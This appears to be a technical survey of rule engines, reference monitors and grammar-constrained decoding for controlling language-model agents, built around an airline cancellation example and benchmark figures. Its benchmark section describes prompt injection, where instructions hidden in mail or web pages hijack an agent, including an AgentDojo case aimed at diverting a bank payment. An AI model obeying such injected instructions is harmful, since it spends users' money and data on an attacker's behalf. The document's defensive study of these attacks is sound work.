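# Symbolic policy engines and neuro-symbolic hybrids for deterministic control of language models

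## What a rule engine can control in a language model

A symbolic policy engine is a program that checks a language model's text, or the actions that text would trigger, against explicit rules and returns a verdict of allow or deny. People write these rules, which together form a policy, in advance and in a form that a computer can evaluate by logic alone. Such engines matter most where a model handles refunds, medical records or company mail, because a model that usually behaves well may not be good enough there. Most working systems are neuro-symbolic hybrids, in which a neural network trained on data produces the text and ordinary code limits the text's effects.

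How much an engine can control depends on where it sits and on what information reaches it there.

### From scores to tool calls

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets the probability

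$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, they would get 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This cycle is the decoding loop. At temperature 0 the sampler skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

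A language model needs tools to do things like cancel a booking, because on its own it only produces text. A model that runs in a loop with tools is an agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either answers the user or calls a tool at each step, and the tool's output is added to the text that the model works from at the next step. A tool call is only text in an agreed format that gives a function's name and arguments. The program around the model parses that text and runs the function.

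This section uses one example throughout. A customer has flown the outbound leg of a business-class round trip and asks an airline's agent to cancel the booking. The case comes from the airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Under those rules, the agent must not cancel once the customer has flown any part of the trip, and must transfer the customer to a human. Business class would otherwise qualify the booking for cancellation, so an agent that overlooks the rule about flown trips would wrongly cancel it. The booking system would not catch the error, because its cancel function does not check the cancellation rules. The policy text tells the agent to check them before calling the function. Hong and colleagues observed that an agent in this benchmark can cancel a flight that has already flown, because the rule appears only in the model's prompt.

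### Four places to put the rule

The earliest point at which a rule engine can act is inside the decoding loop. Before the sampler draws a token, a program can apply a token mask, a yes/no list over the vocabulary that gives forbidden tokens zero probability. A mask computed from a grammar, for instance, keeps every tool call well formed. In the airline case, the masking program has the tokens generated so far and the format rules its designers supplied. It can use these to ensure that the call names an existing function and carries an identifier in the right format, and it could also ban the cancel function for every customer. The mask can depend on whether this customer's outbound flight has left only if someone fetches that fact from the airline's database and builds it into the mask.

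A check on finished text runs later, on the complete reply. It can search for a sentence such as "your booking is cancelled" and withhold it. That works well when the words themselves do the damage, as with a leaked password, but here the damage comes from the cancellation. The cancel function may have run before the agent reported on it, and blocking the report would then leave the customer with no return flight and unaware that it was cancelled.

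A check on the tool call, placed between the model and the function, receives the function's name and the booking's identifier. The check is ordinary code, so it can look up the booking, compare the flight dates with the current time, and deny the call before anything changes. Rules that depend on the conversation are harder for it to check. The same airline policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, and that "yes" is in free text.

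A rule engine can also check actions at the level of the operating system, since tools reach the disk and the network through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A check here covers even a script that the agent wrote and ran by itself, outside the list of approved tools. But the check has only a process, a network address and some bytes to work with, and the bytes may well be encrypted, so a forbidden cancellation looks much like a permitted one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes operating-system concepts as a coarse vocabulary for policies, which often forces a policy to approximate what its owner meant.

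So the tool call is the natural place for the airline rule, provided that the agent has no other route to the bookings.

### What "deterministic" covers

Enforcement is deterministic if the same facts always give the same verdict. In the airline case, the facts are the requested function, the booking's flights and the current time. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) get this property by writing policies in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Datalog evaluation over a finite set of facts always ends and yields one result. Their rules can also refer to provenance, the record of what may have influenced an action.

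These controls do not make the model deterministic. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, a 2026 paper on authorization checks for agents, keeps the language model out of its decision procedure, and its evaluation replays fixed traces because live generation can vary between runs and providers. Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times at that setting, and the share of tasks solved in all of *k* runs fell as *k* grew. If the four runs had been identical, each task would have succeeded every time or never, and the share would have stayed level. Some of the variation may have come from a second model, which played the customer. An agent behind a deterministic check may therefore apologise in one run and attempt the cancellation in the next, but the check blocks the cancellation whenever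 the agent attempts it.

A deterministic engine can still enforce the wrong policy. Palumbo and colleagues state three conditions for their guarantee: the monitor must intercept actions before they take effect, the facts must be faithful, and the policy must express what the user intended. The third is easy to underrate. For example, the airline's database has a status "flying" for a plane that has taken off and not landed. The written rule doesn't specify whether a customer on that plane has already flown part of the trip, so whoever codes it must choose. If that choice is wrong, the engine will repeat the error every time the case comes up.

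Hong and colleagues use "symbolic guardrail" for a check that program logic carries out, and "neural guardrail" for one that depends on a trained model, most often a second language model acting as judge. An engineer can work out from a rule, but not from a network's weights, what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Repeatability doesn't quite separate the two, since a frozen classifier on fixed hardware might also return the same verdict for the same input. Some policies need both kinds of guardrail. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, imagines an assistant with access to email and payments. Code can check exactly that transfers to one recipient stay under a daily cap. It can't check a ban on mailing personal data to unapproved recipients as exactly, because deciding what "contains personal data" takes judgement, and any judge will raise some false alarms and miss some violations.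 Exact checks are still widely applicable enough to be worth having, since Hong and colleagues classed 74% of the requirements they analysed as enforceable by symbolic means.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a separate component that must approve every action dates from a study for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The Air Force needed people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel behind the study assumed that some of them would write hostile programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, which compares every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

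- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs, with no exceptions for favoured programs.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The second requirement is now called complete mediation. The study applied the requirements to a mainframe of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

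A language model fails the third requirement by a much wider margin, so a rule in the prompt is not a monitor, however reliably the model follows it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and put all enforcement outside it. The airline check meets the second requirement only if every path to the bookings runs through it. If the agent also has a general database tool, the check on the cancel function guarantees nothing about cancellations.

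### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor has limits. Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a mechanism judges one execution at a time and has no knowledge of the future. It must therefore reject a bad execution after finitely many steps, and once it has rejected a beginning, no continuation can redeem it. Policies that fit these constraints are safety properties. In symbols, a set $\Gamma$ of permitted executions is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$ outside $\Gamma$,

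$$\exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma,$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any continuation. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce nothing else.

The rule "send no message after reading a file" passes the test, and an automaton with two states enforces it. The automaton starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on has no transition for a send. The rule "whoever pays receives the service" fails because the service might still come, however long the customer has waited. The nearest enforceable rule forbids the seller to do anything except serve once the customer has paid, but a seller who does nothing still complies with it.

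The airline policy contains one rule of each sort. "Do not cancel after a flown segment" is a safety property because making the forbidden call violates the rule. "Transfer the customer to a human" would be a safety property only if it had a deadline. A monitor that can only watch and halt can block the cancellation and every later tool call except the transfer, but it cannot make the transfer happen.

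Being a safety property is necessary and not sufficient. Schneider's own counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Its violation shows in finite time, but no monitor can halt the clock. (With steps in place of seconds the rule becomes enforceable, because a monitor can stop the program from taking steps.)

Ray extended the analysis to agents, whose actions are often irreversible. A gate that must rule on each action before it runs cannot enforce the policy "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks the runs in which the confirmation would have come. A stronger mechanism could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, if the application tolerates the delay. Other policies concern several runs at once, such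 as a rule that a scheduling assistant's proposals must not depend on why a slot is busy. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor that checks each run in isolation can catch violations of such a policy only if it also raises false alarms.

### Two benchmarks

Measurements of what enforcement costs and prevents often come from two test suites, one about an agent's own mistakes and the other about attacks.

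τ²-bench extends an earlier suite by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and talks to a customer whom another language model plays. There are 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 in telecoms, where the customer has tools too. In the original suite the agent succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues concede that this can miss violations, such as a return that the agent issued without asking for confirmation. There is a converse weakness in cases like the flown booking: the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so on that criterion an agent that does nothing scores as well as one that refuses for the right reason.

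Yao and colleagues also introduced the measure pass^k, the chance that all of *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success chance θ it equals θ to the power *k*. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will get through eight runs without a failure only 43% of the time. To estimate the measure from *n* recorded runs with *c* successes, one computes

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

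the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, pass^2 comes to 3/6, or 50%. For a company that serves the same request thousands of times this is a more honest figure than the average success rate.

The airline scores call for caution because in 13 of the 100 airline conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed, the simulated customer made an error that made the task impossible to complete. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a corrected 2026 release of the retail and airline tasks, so scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

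*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, includes an attacker. It measures prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model takes them for commands. The attack works because a model receives both instructions and data as text, with no formal mark to tell them apart. The first version has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking). It pairs every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, so banking's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four settings give 629 in total. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

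The suite reports utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with and without an attack. It also reports the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two measures need to be read together because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The suite scores both with code that inspects the state of the simulated accounts, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as a judge.

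A low attack success rate shows only that the attacks tried did not work. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they intended their suite to include new attacks designed against each new defence. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a neural guardrail on that suite and on a newer one, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that ignores every instruction it finds in data would fail some AgentDyn tasks.

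## XGrammar: forbidding tokens that break a grammar

Rules about the output's form fit best inside the decoding loop. A program that runs tool calls must first parse them, and it can't if the model drops a bracket or puts a friendly sentence before the call. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by applying a token mask at every step, so that the sampler can pick only tokens that can still lead to a valid result. The rules are usually written as a context-free grammar, a finite set of rewriting rules that lets structures nest inside one another, as they do in JSON, the text format that most tool calls use.

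Computing masks quickly enough is hard because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a server may need more than a hundred new masks a second for every user. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) introduced XGrammar, an engine that made mask computation fast enough for everyday JSON. It is now one of the main mask engines in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models.

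### A mask worked by hand

Take a grammar with a single rule, in which a value is either the digit 1 or an object whose key "a" holds another value:

`V → 1 | {"a":V}`

This permits `1`, `{"a":1}`, `{"a":{"a":1}}` and so on, nested to any depth. Suppose the vocabulary has eight tokens: `{`, `"a"`, `:`, `1`, `}`, `}}`, `yes`, and a token that ends the text. The token `}}` spans two grammar symbols because it closes two objects. Real vocabularies contain many such tokens, since their makers choose frequent character strings without regard to grammar.

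A text token $v$ is allowed after the text $x$ if some continuation $z$ completes a string in the permitted set $L$:

$$m(v) = 1 \iff \exists z:\ x\,v\,z \in L.$$

The end token is allowed only if $x$ is already a complete permitted string. With the tokens in the order above, the masks are:

| Text so far | Allowed next | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `1` | 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| `{` | `"a"` | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
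| `{"a":` | `{` or `1` | 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| `{"a":1` | `}` | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| `{"a":{"a":1` | `}` or `}}` | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| `{"a":1}` | end | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The fourth and fifth texts end in the same five characters but get different masks. The grammar allows `}}` when two objects are open but not when only one is, because the second brace would have nothing to close. So the engine has to track how many objects are open.

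Once it has the mask, the engine sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those tokens zero probability and rescales the rest:

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}.$$

If the model assigns 60% to `yes`, 30% to `{` and 10% to `1`, masking `yes` raises `{` to 75% and `1` to 25%. The allowed tokens keep their ratio at each step, but over a whole answer the rescaling can bias the output.

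At some steps the grammar allows only one continuation. For example, `"a"` must follow `{`, and a colon must follow `"a"`. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) uses this kind of predictability to speed up generation. The grammar proposes several upcoming tokens and the model checks them in one pass, a technique called speculative decoding. The speedup shrinks when the server handles many requests at once.

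### From a lookup table to a stack

The simplest way to compute a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary against the grammar at every step. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, avoids this for regular expressions, which describe patterns without unlimited nesting. A finite automaton can recognise such a pattern by moving between a fixed number of states as it reads characters. Before generation starts, Outlines tests every token from every state and builds an index from each state to the tokens the automaton can read from there. Computing a mask is then a lookup, and the average time it takes does not depend on the size of the vocabulary.

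One worked example uses an automaton for decimal numbers and the five tokens `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, only `A` is forbidden. If the sampler picks `.2`, the number has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` are allowed from then on.

No finite automaton can handle the toy grammar in full, because the number of open objects it would have to count has no upper limit. A pushdown automaton can, because it adds a stack, pushing an entry when an object opens and popping it when the object closes. Willard and Louf outlined an extension to pushdown automata. The library has a function for general grammars, but *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that calling it raised a "not implemented" error.

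A stack of unlimited height has infinitely many configurations, so XGrammar cannot store a mask for each one. However, the top of the stack is enough to determine whether almost every token is allowed. For each position in the grammar, XGrammar therefore sorts the vocabulary in advance into accepted, rejected and context-dependent tokens. Just before a closing brace in the toy grammar, for example, `}` is accepted whatever lies deeper in the stack, and six other tokens, including the end token, are rejected. Only `}}` is context-dependent, because its first character closes the current object and whether the second is allowed depends on the next stack entry down. During generation, the engine looks up the stored results for the other seven tokens and runs the parser only for `}}`.

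Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 context-dependent tokens for JSON with Llama 3.1's vocabulary, less than 1% of the total. They cut the number to 120 by working out in advance what can follow the end of each rule anywhere in the grammar. In the toy example, this step would remove a token such as `}:` from the context-dependent set, since no colon ever follows a closing brace, but would keep `}}`.

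In XGrammar's tests on general JSON, a plain pushdown automaton took 65.8 milliseconds per mask. Merging redundant states cut this to 38.3 milliseconds. Storing the token classes made the largest difference, cutting it to 0.154 milliseconds, and the remaining optimisations brought it down to 0.018.

XGrammar also computes the mask on the processor while the graphics card (GPU) runs the model. It can do this because the mask and the model's scores for the next token both depend only on the text so far, and the mask isn't needed until the sampler picks a token. The paper bases its claim of "near-zero overhead" on tests of Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100 card. Each token took 6.2 milliseconds without a JSON schema and 6.3 with one, or 9.0 and 9.2 with 16 requests at a time.

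### Two kinds of delay

Those times per token exclude compiling the grammar, which an engine does before it generates the first token. Compiling means building the automaton and, in XGrammar's case, sorting the vocabulary for every position. It delays the start of the answer once, while computing the mask adds time at every token.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WGRAMMAR*, measured the two separately. One of their tasks was to write an outline of a web document in an HTML-like format that XGrammar needed more than 60 rules to describe. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on A100 cards, one request at a time. Without any constraint the first token took 526 milliseconds and each later one 11.7. The engines added the following:

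| Engine | Added before the first token | Added per later token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 120,235 ms | 24.0 ms |
| XGrammar | 2,748 ms | 1.6 ms |
| WGrammar | 11 ms | 0.7 ms |

Two minutes of compilation is too long for a live service, even if the lookups afterwards are fast. WGrammar avoids most of this delay by compiling the fixed parts of a format in advance and filling in the rest when a request arrives. It also uses finite automata instead of a stack, which works because these formats have limited nesting. However, someone must write the templates by hand to get the best speed.

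### XGrammar-2 and changing sets of tools

Compilation is a bigger problem for agents, because the grammar depends on the available tools, which can differ between requests. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 100 requests, each given a random set of tools from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar appeared twice, so storing whole grammars was useless. But 80% of the substructures had already appeared when each request drew 100 tools, and 96% had when each drew 500.

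XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars. It computes a fingerprint for each part from its structure and the fingerprints of the parts it refers to, so identical parts match even if they come from different requests. If a part matches but different text may follow it in the new grammar, the engine rechecks only the tokens this could affect.

An agent also switches between free text and structured calls within a single answer. A new construct called TagDispatch handles this. While the model writes free text, the engine scans for registered tags, such as the text that opens a call to a weather function. When a tag appears, the engine enforces the grammar for that function's arguments until they are complete, then lets the model write freely again. An ordinary grammar can express the same logic, but with 100 tags it took 15.5 seconds to compile, compared with 2.0 seconds for TagDispatch.

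XGrammar later replaced its pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, an algorithm from 1970. When a text fits a grammar in several ways, a pushdown automaton can need exponentially many states to track them all. An Earley parser keeps a set of partial matches for each position in the text. Each match records a rule, how much of it has been matched, and where the match began, so the parser can reuse work across different interpretations of the text.

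Two more changes reduce compile time. Just-in-time compilation computes the masks for a grammar position only when generation first reaches it, which saves work because a typical answer visits few of the positions in a grammar with hundreds of tools. Repetition compression handles limits such as "at most 1,000 characters", which would expand naively into about a thousand nearly identical states. XGrammar-2 merges most of them into one state with a counter.

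Linzhang Li and colleagues added these techniques one at a time and measured the effect on a collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas:

| Version | Preprocessing | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Earley parser alone | 4,960 ms | 45.5 µs |
| + just-in-time compilation | 612 ms | 722.5 µs |
| + cache across grammars | 535 ms | 333.8 µs |
| + repetition compression | 5.4 ms | 126.5 µs |

Just-in-time compilation cut preprocessing to an eighth and made each mask sixteen times slower, because work that used to happen before the answer now happens during it. Even the finished engine is nearly three times slower per mask than the version it started from. For a schema that serves a single answer this is still an excellent trade. The finished engine saves 4,955 milliseconds at the start and loses 81 microseconds per token, so the answer would have to run to some 61,000 tokens before the loss caught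 up. A company that sends millions of requests through one unchanging schema is in a different position. It pays for compilation once, and might prefer the faster masks. (The averages also hide a long tail: repetition compression helps enormously on a few schemas.)

The tests compared XGrammar-2 with XGrammar 0.1.19 and llguidance 1.2.0 on conversations with tool calls, using one thread of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor. XGrammar-2 compiled its grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar took more than 1,000. llguidance, which is also built on an Earley parser, does very little work in advance. It took about 250 microseconds per token on OpenAI's response format and more than 1,000 on Llama's tool-calling format.

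The full-system tests ran models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in SGLang on a machine with an RTX 5090 GPU and a Xeon Platinum 8470Q processor. Latency with XGrammar-2 was within 6% of latency without constraints. With 128 requests at a time, Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,938 tokens a second under XGrammar-2 and 738 under the older XGrammar.

### A budget for one step

Whether the time taken to compute a mask matters depends on what else happens in the same step. Servers process requests in batches, so one run of the model produces a token for each request. Each request needs its own mask because its text so far is different.

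Suppose that a mask takes 250 microseconds, that a single processor thread computes all of them, and that one step of the model takes 10 milliseconds whatever the batch size. (In practice larger batches slow the model somewhat.) *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a formula for the length of a step under ideal overlap:

$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{model}},\, T_{\text{mask}}) + T_{\text{sync}} + T_{\text{select}},$$

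where the last two terms cover the hand-over between processor and GPU and the choice of a token. Without overlap, a sum replaces the maximum. If the last two terms are zero, the budget looks like this:

| Batch | All masks | Step without overlap | Step with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 0.25 ms | 10.25 ms | 10 ms |
| 128 requests | 32 ms | 42 ms | 32 ms |

For one request, computing the mask adds 2.5% to the step time without overlap and nothing with it. For 128 requests, the step takes 4.2 times as long as the model alone. Overlap reduces that only to 3.2 times, because it can hide at most 10 milliseconds of mask computation, which is enough for 40 requests. Eight threads that shared the load evenly would finish 128 masks in 4 milliseconds, which overlap could hide completely.

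A server can be slow at constrained decoding even when XGrammar computes each mask quickly. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) timed XGrammar at 5.8 microseconds per mask when the constraint was only a list of permitted strings, such as tool names. At that rate, 128 masks take 0.74 milliseconds. But on a full vLLM server with 256 requests at a time, XGrammar handled 7.5 requests a second, while their own method handled 219. Their method stores the list as a tree that merges shared beginnings, with a ready-made mask at every node. It computes masks about seven times faster than XGrammar. They attribute the rest of the gap to the server's usual machinery for constrained decoding, which their stored masks can bypass.

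More ordinary conditions give milder numbers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, expected JSON constraints to at least halve the throughput of vLLM 0.23 at batches of 8 and above. The slowdown turned out to be between 1.05 and 1.27 times:

| Model | Batch | Unconstrained | Constrained | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 1,155 tokens/s | 908 tokens/s | 1.27× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1,121 tokens/s | 1,063 tokens/s | 1.05× |
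| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 4,387 tokens/s | 3,685 tokens/s | 1.19× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,460 tokens/s | 4,156 tokens/s | 1.07× |

Verma suspects that overlap explains the small slowdown but did not time the masks themselves. If the batches stayed full, the figures imply that the constraint added roughly 1.9 milliseconds to each Qwen step at batch 8 and 1.4 at batch 32. A single thread computing the masks with no overlap would have taken four times as long at batch 32 as at batch 8. Most of the added time therefore looks like a fixed overhead per step, as one would expect if most of the mask computation overlapped with other work.

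### Grammars that break the budget

JSON is an easy grammar. Programming languages have many more rules, and an engine that must run its parser on many tokens at each step pays more every time the parser does. Sullivan and Koller tested XGrammar-2 on C++ and on Bython, a variant of Python that marks blocks with braces. They used an H100 card and ran the engine on 16 processor threads. These are the average seconds per task for Llama 3.2 3B, with CFGZIP, their own addition to the engine, in the last column:

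| Output | Batch | Unconstrained | XGrammar-2 | With CFGZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 1 | 3.42 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| C++ | 1 | 1.42 | 2.14 | 1.47 |
| C++ | 8 | 0.46 | 1.27 | 0.59 |
| Bython | 1 | 1.39 | 12.55 | 1.76 |
| Bython | 8 | 0.25 | 44.51 | 0.59 |

With the same model, XGrammar adds 5% overhead on JSON but makes Bython 178 times slower at batch 8. At batch 16, the Bython runs had not finished after 24 hours. "Near-zero overhead" can therefore be true for simple grammars, whose masks can be computed before the model finishes its step, while Sullivan and Koller's "intractably high overhead" can be true for complex grammars, whose masks take longer. The gap widens as the batch grows. Model size also matters, because a small model finishes its step sooner and leaves less time to compute the masks without delaying generation.

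Batching also makes delays from slow masks more frequent, because the whole batch has to wait for its slowest mask. If one mask in a hundred is slow, slow masks delay 1% of steps for a single request, 8% for a batch of 8, and 72% for a batch of 128. The average time per mask can therefore be low even when most of the server's steps are delayed.

CFGZIP reduces the number of tokens to check by grouping tokens that are interchangeable under the grammar. If the toy grammar also allowed the digit 2, then `1` and `2` would be valid in exactly the same places, so checking one would be enough. CFGZIP sorted Llama's 128,256 tokens into about 3,100 classes for C++ and about 255 for JSON. No algorithm can find all interchangeable tokens for every context-free grammar, so CFGZIP uses a stricter test and groups tokens only if they have the same effect on the parser's stack. This may leave some interchangeable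 tokens in separate classes, but it never merges tokens that differ, so the output is identical to that of the original engine. The sorting takes between a third of a second and two seconds, which is more time than it saves for a small JSON schema that a server uses only once.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026; a different Li and a different Dong) goes further and removes context-dependent tokens altogether. For each token, the method builds a finite automaton that reads the parser's stack and accepts it exactly when the token is valid. It then merges these automata into one. The toy grammar shows why this can work. Just before a closing brace, infinitely many stacks are possible, but only two masks: one for a single open object and one for two or more. An automaton can tell these cases apart by looking at the top two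 stack entries. During generation, the engine reads the stack once and retrieves a precomputed mask.

This took 2.4 microseconds per mask for Java on one processor thread with Llama 3's vocabulary, compared with 1,352 for llguidance and 310,000, or nearly a third of a second, for XGrammar. It was 300 to 700 times faster than llguidance, the fastest rival, across the programming languages, and about 30 times faster on JSON schemas. In the same test, XGrammar averaged 26 milliseconds per mask on JSON schemas, whereas Dong and colleagues had reported less than 0.04 milliseconds. The two results come from different collections of schemas, so they don't contradict each other, but JSON schemas evidently vary widely in difficulty.

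The method shifts computation to the preparation stage, which took Yongmin Li and colleagues about half a minute for a typical JSON schema, 8 minutes for Java, and 1.3 hours and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. A model's developer could do this once for a popular language and share the result, but an agent whose tools change with every request could not wait for it and still depends on fast compilation. The large gains on hard grammars are therefore limited to formats that stay fixed. The method also works only for deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two readings at once, although most programming languages and JSON schemas can take that form. A grammar that gains new rules in the middle of an answer is even harder for any engine that prepares its masks in advance. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) addresses this case.

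### What the mask guarantees

If an engine is exact, every completed text it allows belongs to the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states this guarantee and adds that it does not ensure that generation will end or that the text's meaning is correct.

The more practical gap is that generation may never finish. At each step the mask ensures only that some valid ending exists, and that ending may be far away. In the toy grammar, the model can legally open a new object every time a value is due, so the text is never complete and the mask always forbids the end token. Only the server's length limit will stop it, leaving a fragment such as `{"a":{"a":`, which no parser accepts. In Sullivan and Koller's tests with a 500-token limit, constrained decoding raised the share of Llama 3.2 3B's Bython programs that were syntactically correct from 7% to 52%. They attribute the remaining failures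 to answers that the limit cut short. A program that relies on the guarantee therefore has to check why generation stopped. For a tool call, at least, this failure is fairly safe, because the program has no complete call to run.

The guarantee also requires the mask to be exact, and some engines don't meet that condition. Sullivan and Koller list two, SynCode and GreatGramma, that sometimes let invalid tokens through. In their tests, llguidance made the opposite error and rejected valid C++ and Bython. An overly strict mask is harder to notice because the output is still well-formed, even though some correct answers are ruled out. With tag-triggered switching, the guarantee also applies only after a tag has appeared, so the model may write prose and never call a tool.

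Valid form is also only a small part of what makes a call correct. When Linzhang Li and colleagues applied XGrammar-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of outputs that fitted the schema rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 6% to 33%. In a similar test, Verma found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change how many were correct. In the airline case, the same grammar accepts both a permitted cancellation and a forbidden one, such as cancelling a half-flown trip.

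## How masking shifts a model's choices and its accuracy

Masking can make some complete valid answers far too likely, because it checks only whether a token can lead to a valid ending, not how probable that ending is.

### Five random bits

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that writes five bits and gives all 32 possible strings the same probability. The grammar permits every string that starts with 1, but after an initial 0 it permits only more zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. They are equally likely under the model, so each should get a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

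Masking produces 00000 half the time. Both bits are legal at the start, so the mask changes nothing and the sampler picks 0 with probability 1/2. For each of the next four bits, the mask forbids 1, which raises the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1. Without the mask, the model would follow the first 0 with four more zeros only one time in 16.

The missing quantity is the survival probability $h$, the chance that the model would reach a valid ending from a given prefix if it wrote without a mask. Here $h$ is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1, which makes it 17/32 at the start. The correct probability of a token $v$ after a prefix $x$ then follows from Bayes' rule, as *Attention Meets Reachability* shows:

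$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}.$$

This gives 1/2 × 1/16 ÷ 17/32 = 1/17 for a first bit of 0 and 16/17 for a first bit of 1. Masking treats $h$ as equal for all allowed tokens, so it is exact at a step only when they do have the same $h$.

The distortion can occur even without a lopsided grammar. In another example from the same paper, the only valid strings are `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40%. After `a` it stops with probability 10%, and after `b` it writes `a` with probability 1%. Masking yields `ba` 40% of the time instead of the correct 6%.

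For a real model, nobody can compute $h$ exactly except for small or very regular grammars, because it is a sum over every valid continuation and each continuation needs its own run of the network. The problem remains hard even with a trivial model, because anyone who can compute $h$ can also count the valid strings. In the five-bit example, multiplying $h$ after 0 and after 1 by 16 and adding the results gives 1 + 16 = 17, the number of valid strings. Counting the strings of a given length that a context-free grammar permits is a standard hard problem. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, use this link to prove that computing $h$ is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution. Practical methods therefore estimate $h$, sometimes with a second, simpler model as in Ctrl-G, or use sampling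 to avoid computing it.

### Corrections that draw more samples

The simplest exact method is to let the model write without a mask and discard invalid results. In the five-bit example, this takes about two attempts per valid string. It is impractical for stricter formats. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B wrote test scripts for the SQLite database, only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar.

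Park and colleagues introduced ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) in 2024. It starts by treating every allowed prefix as certain to lead to a valid output, then subtracts the probability of each invalid continuation it finds. In the five-bit example, ruling out 01 lowers the estimate of $h$ after 0 from 1 to 1/2, and also ruling out 001, 0001 and 00001 brings it to the correct 1/16. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the method works when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down when there are many errors, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than those from plain masking.

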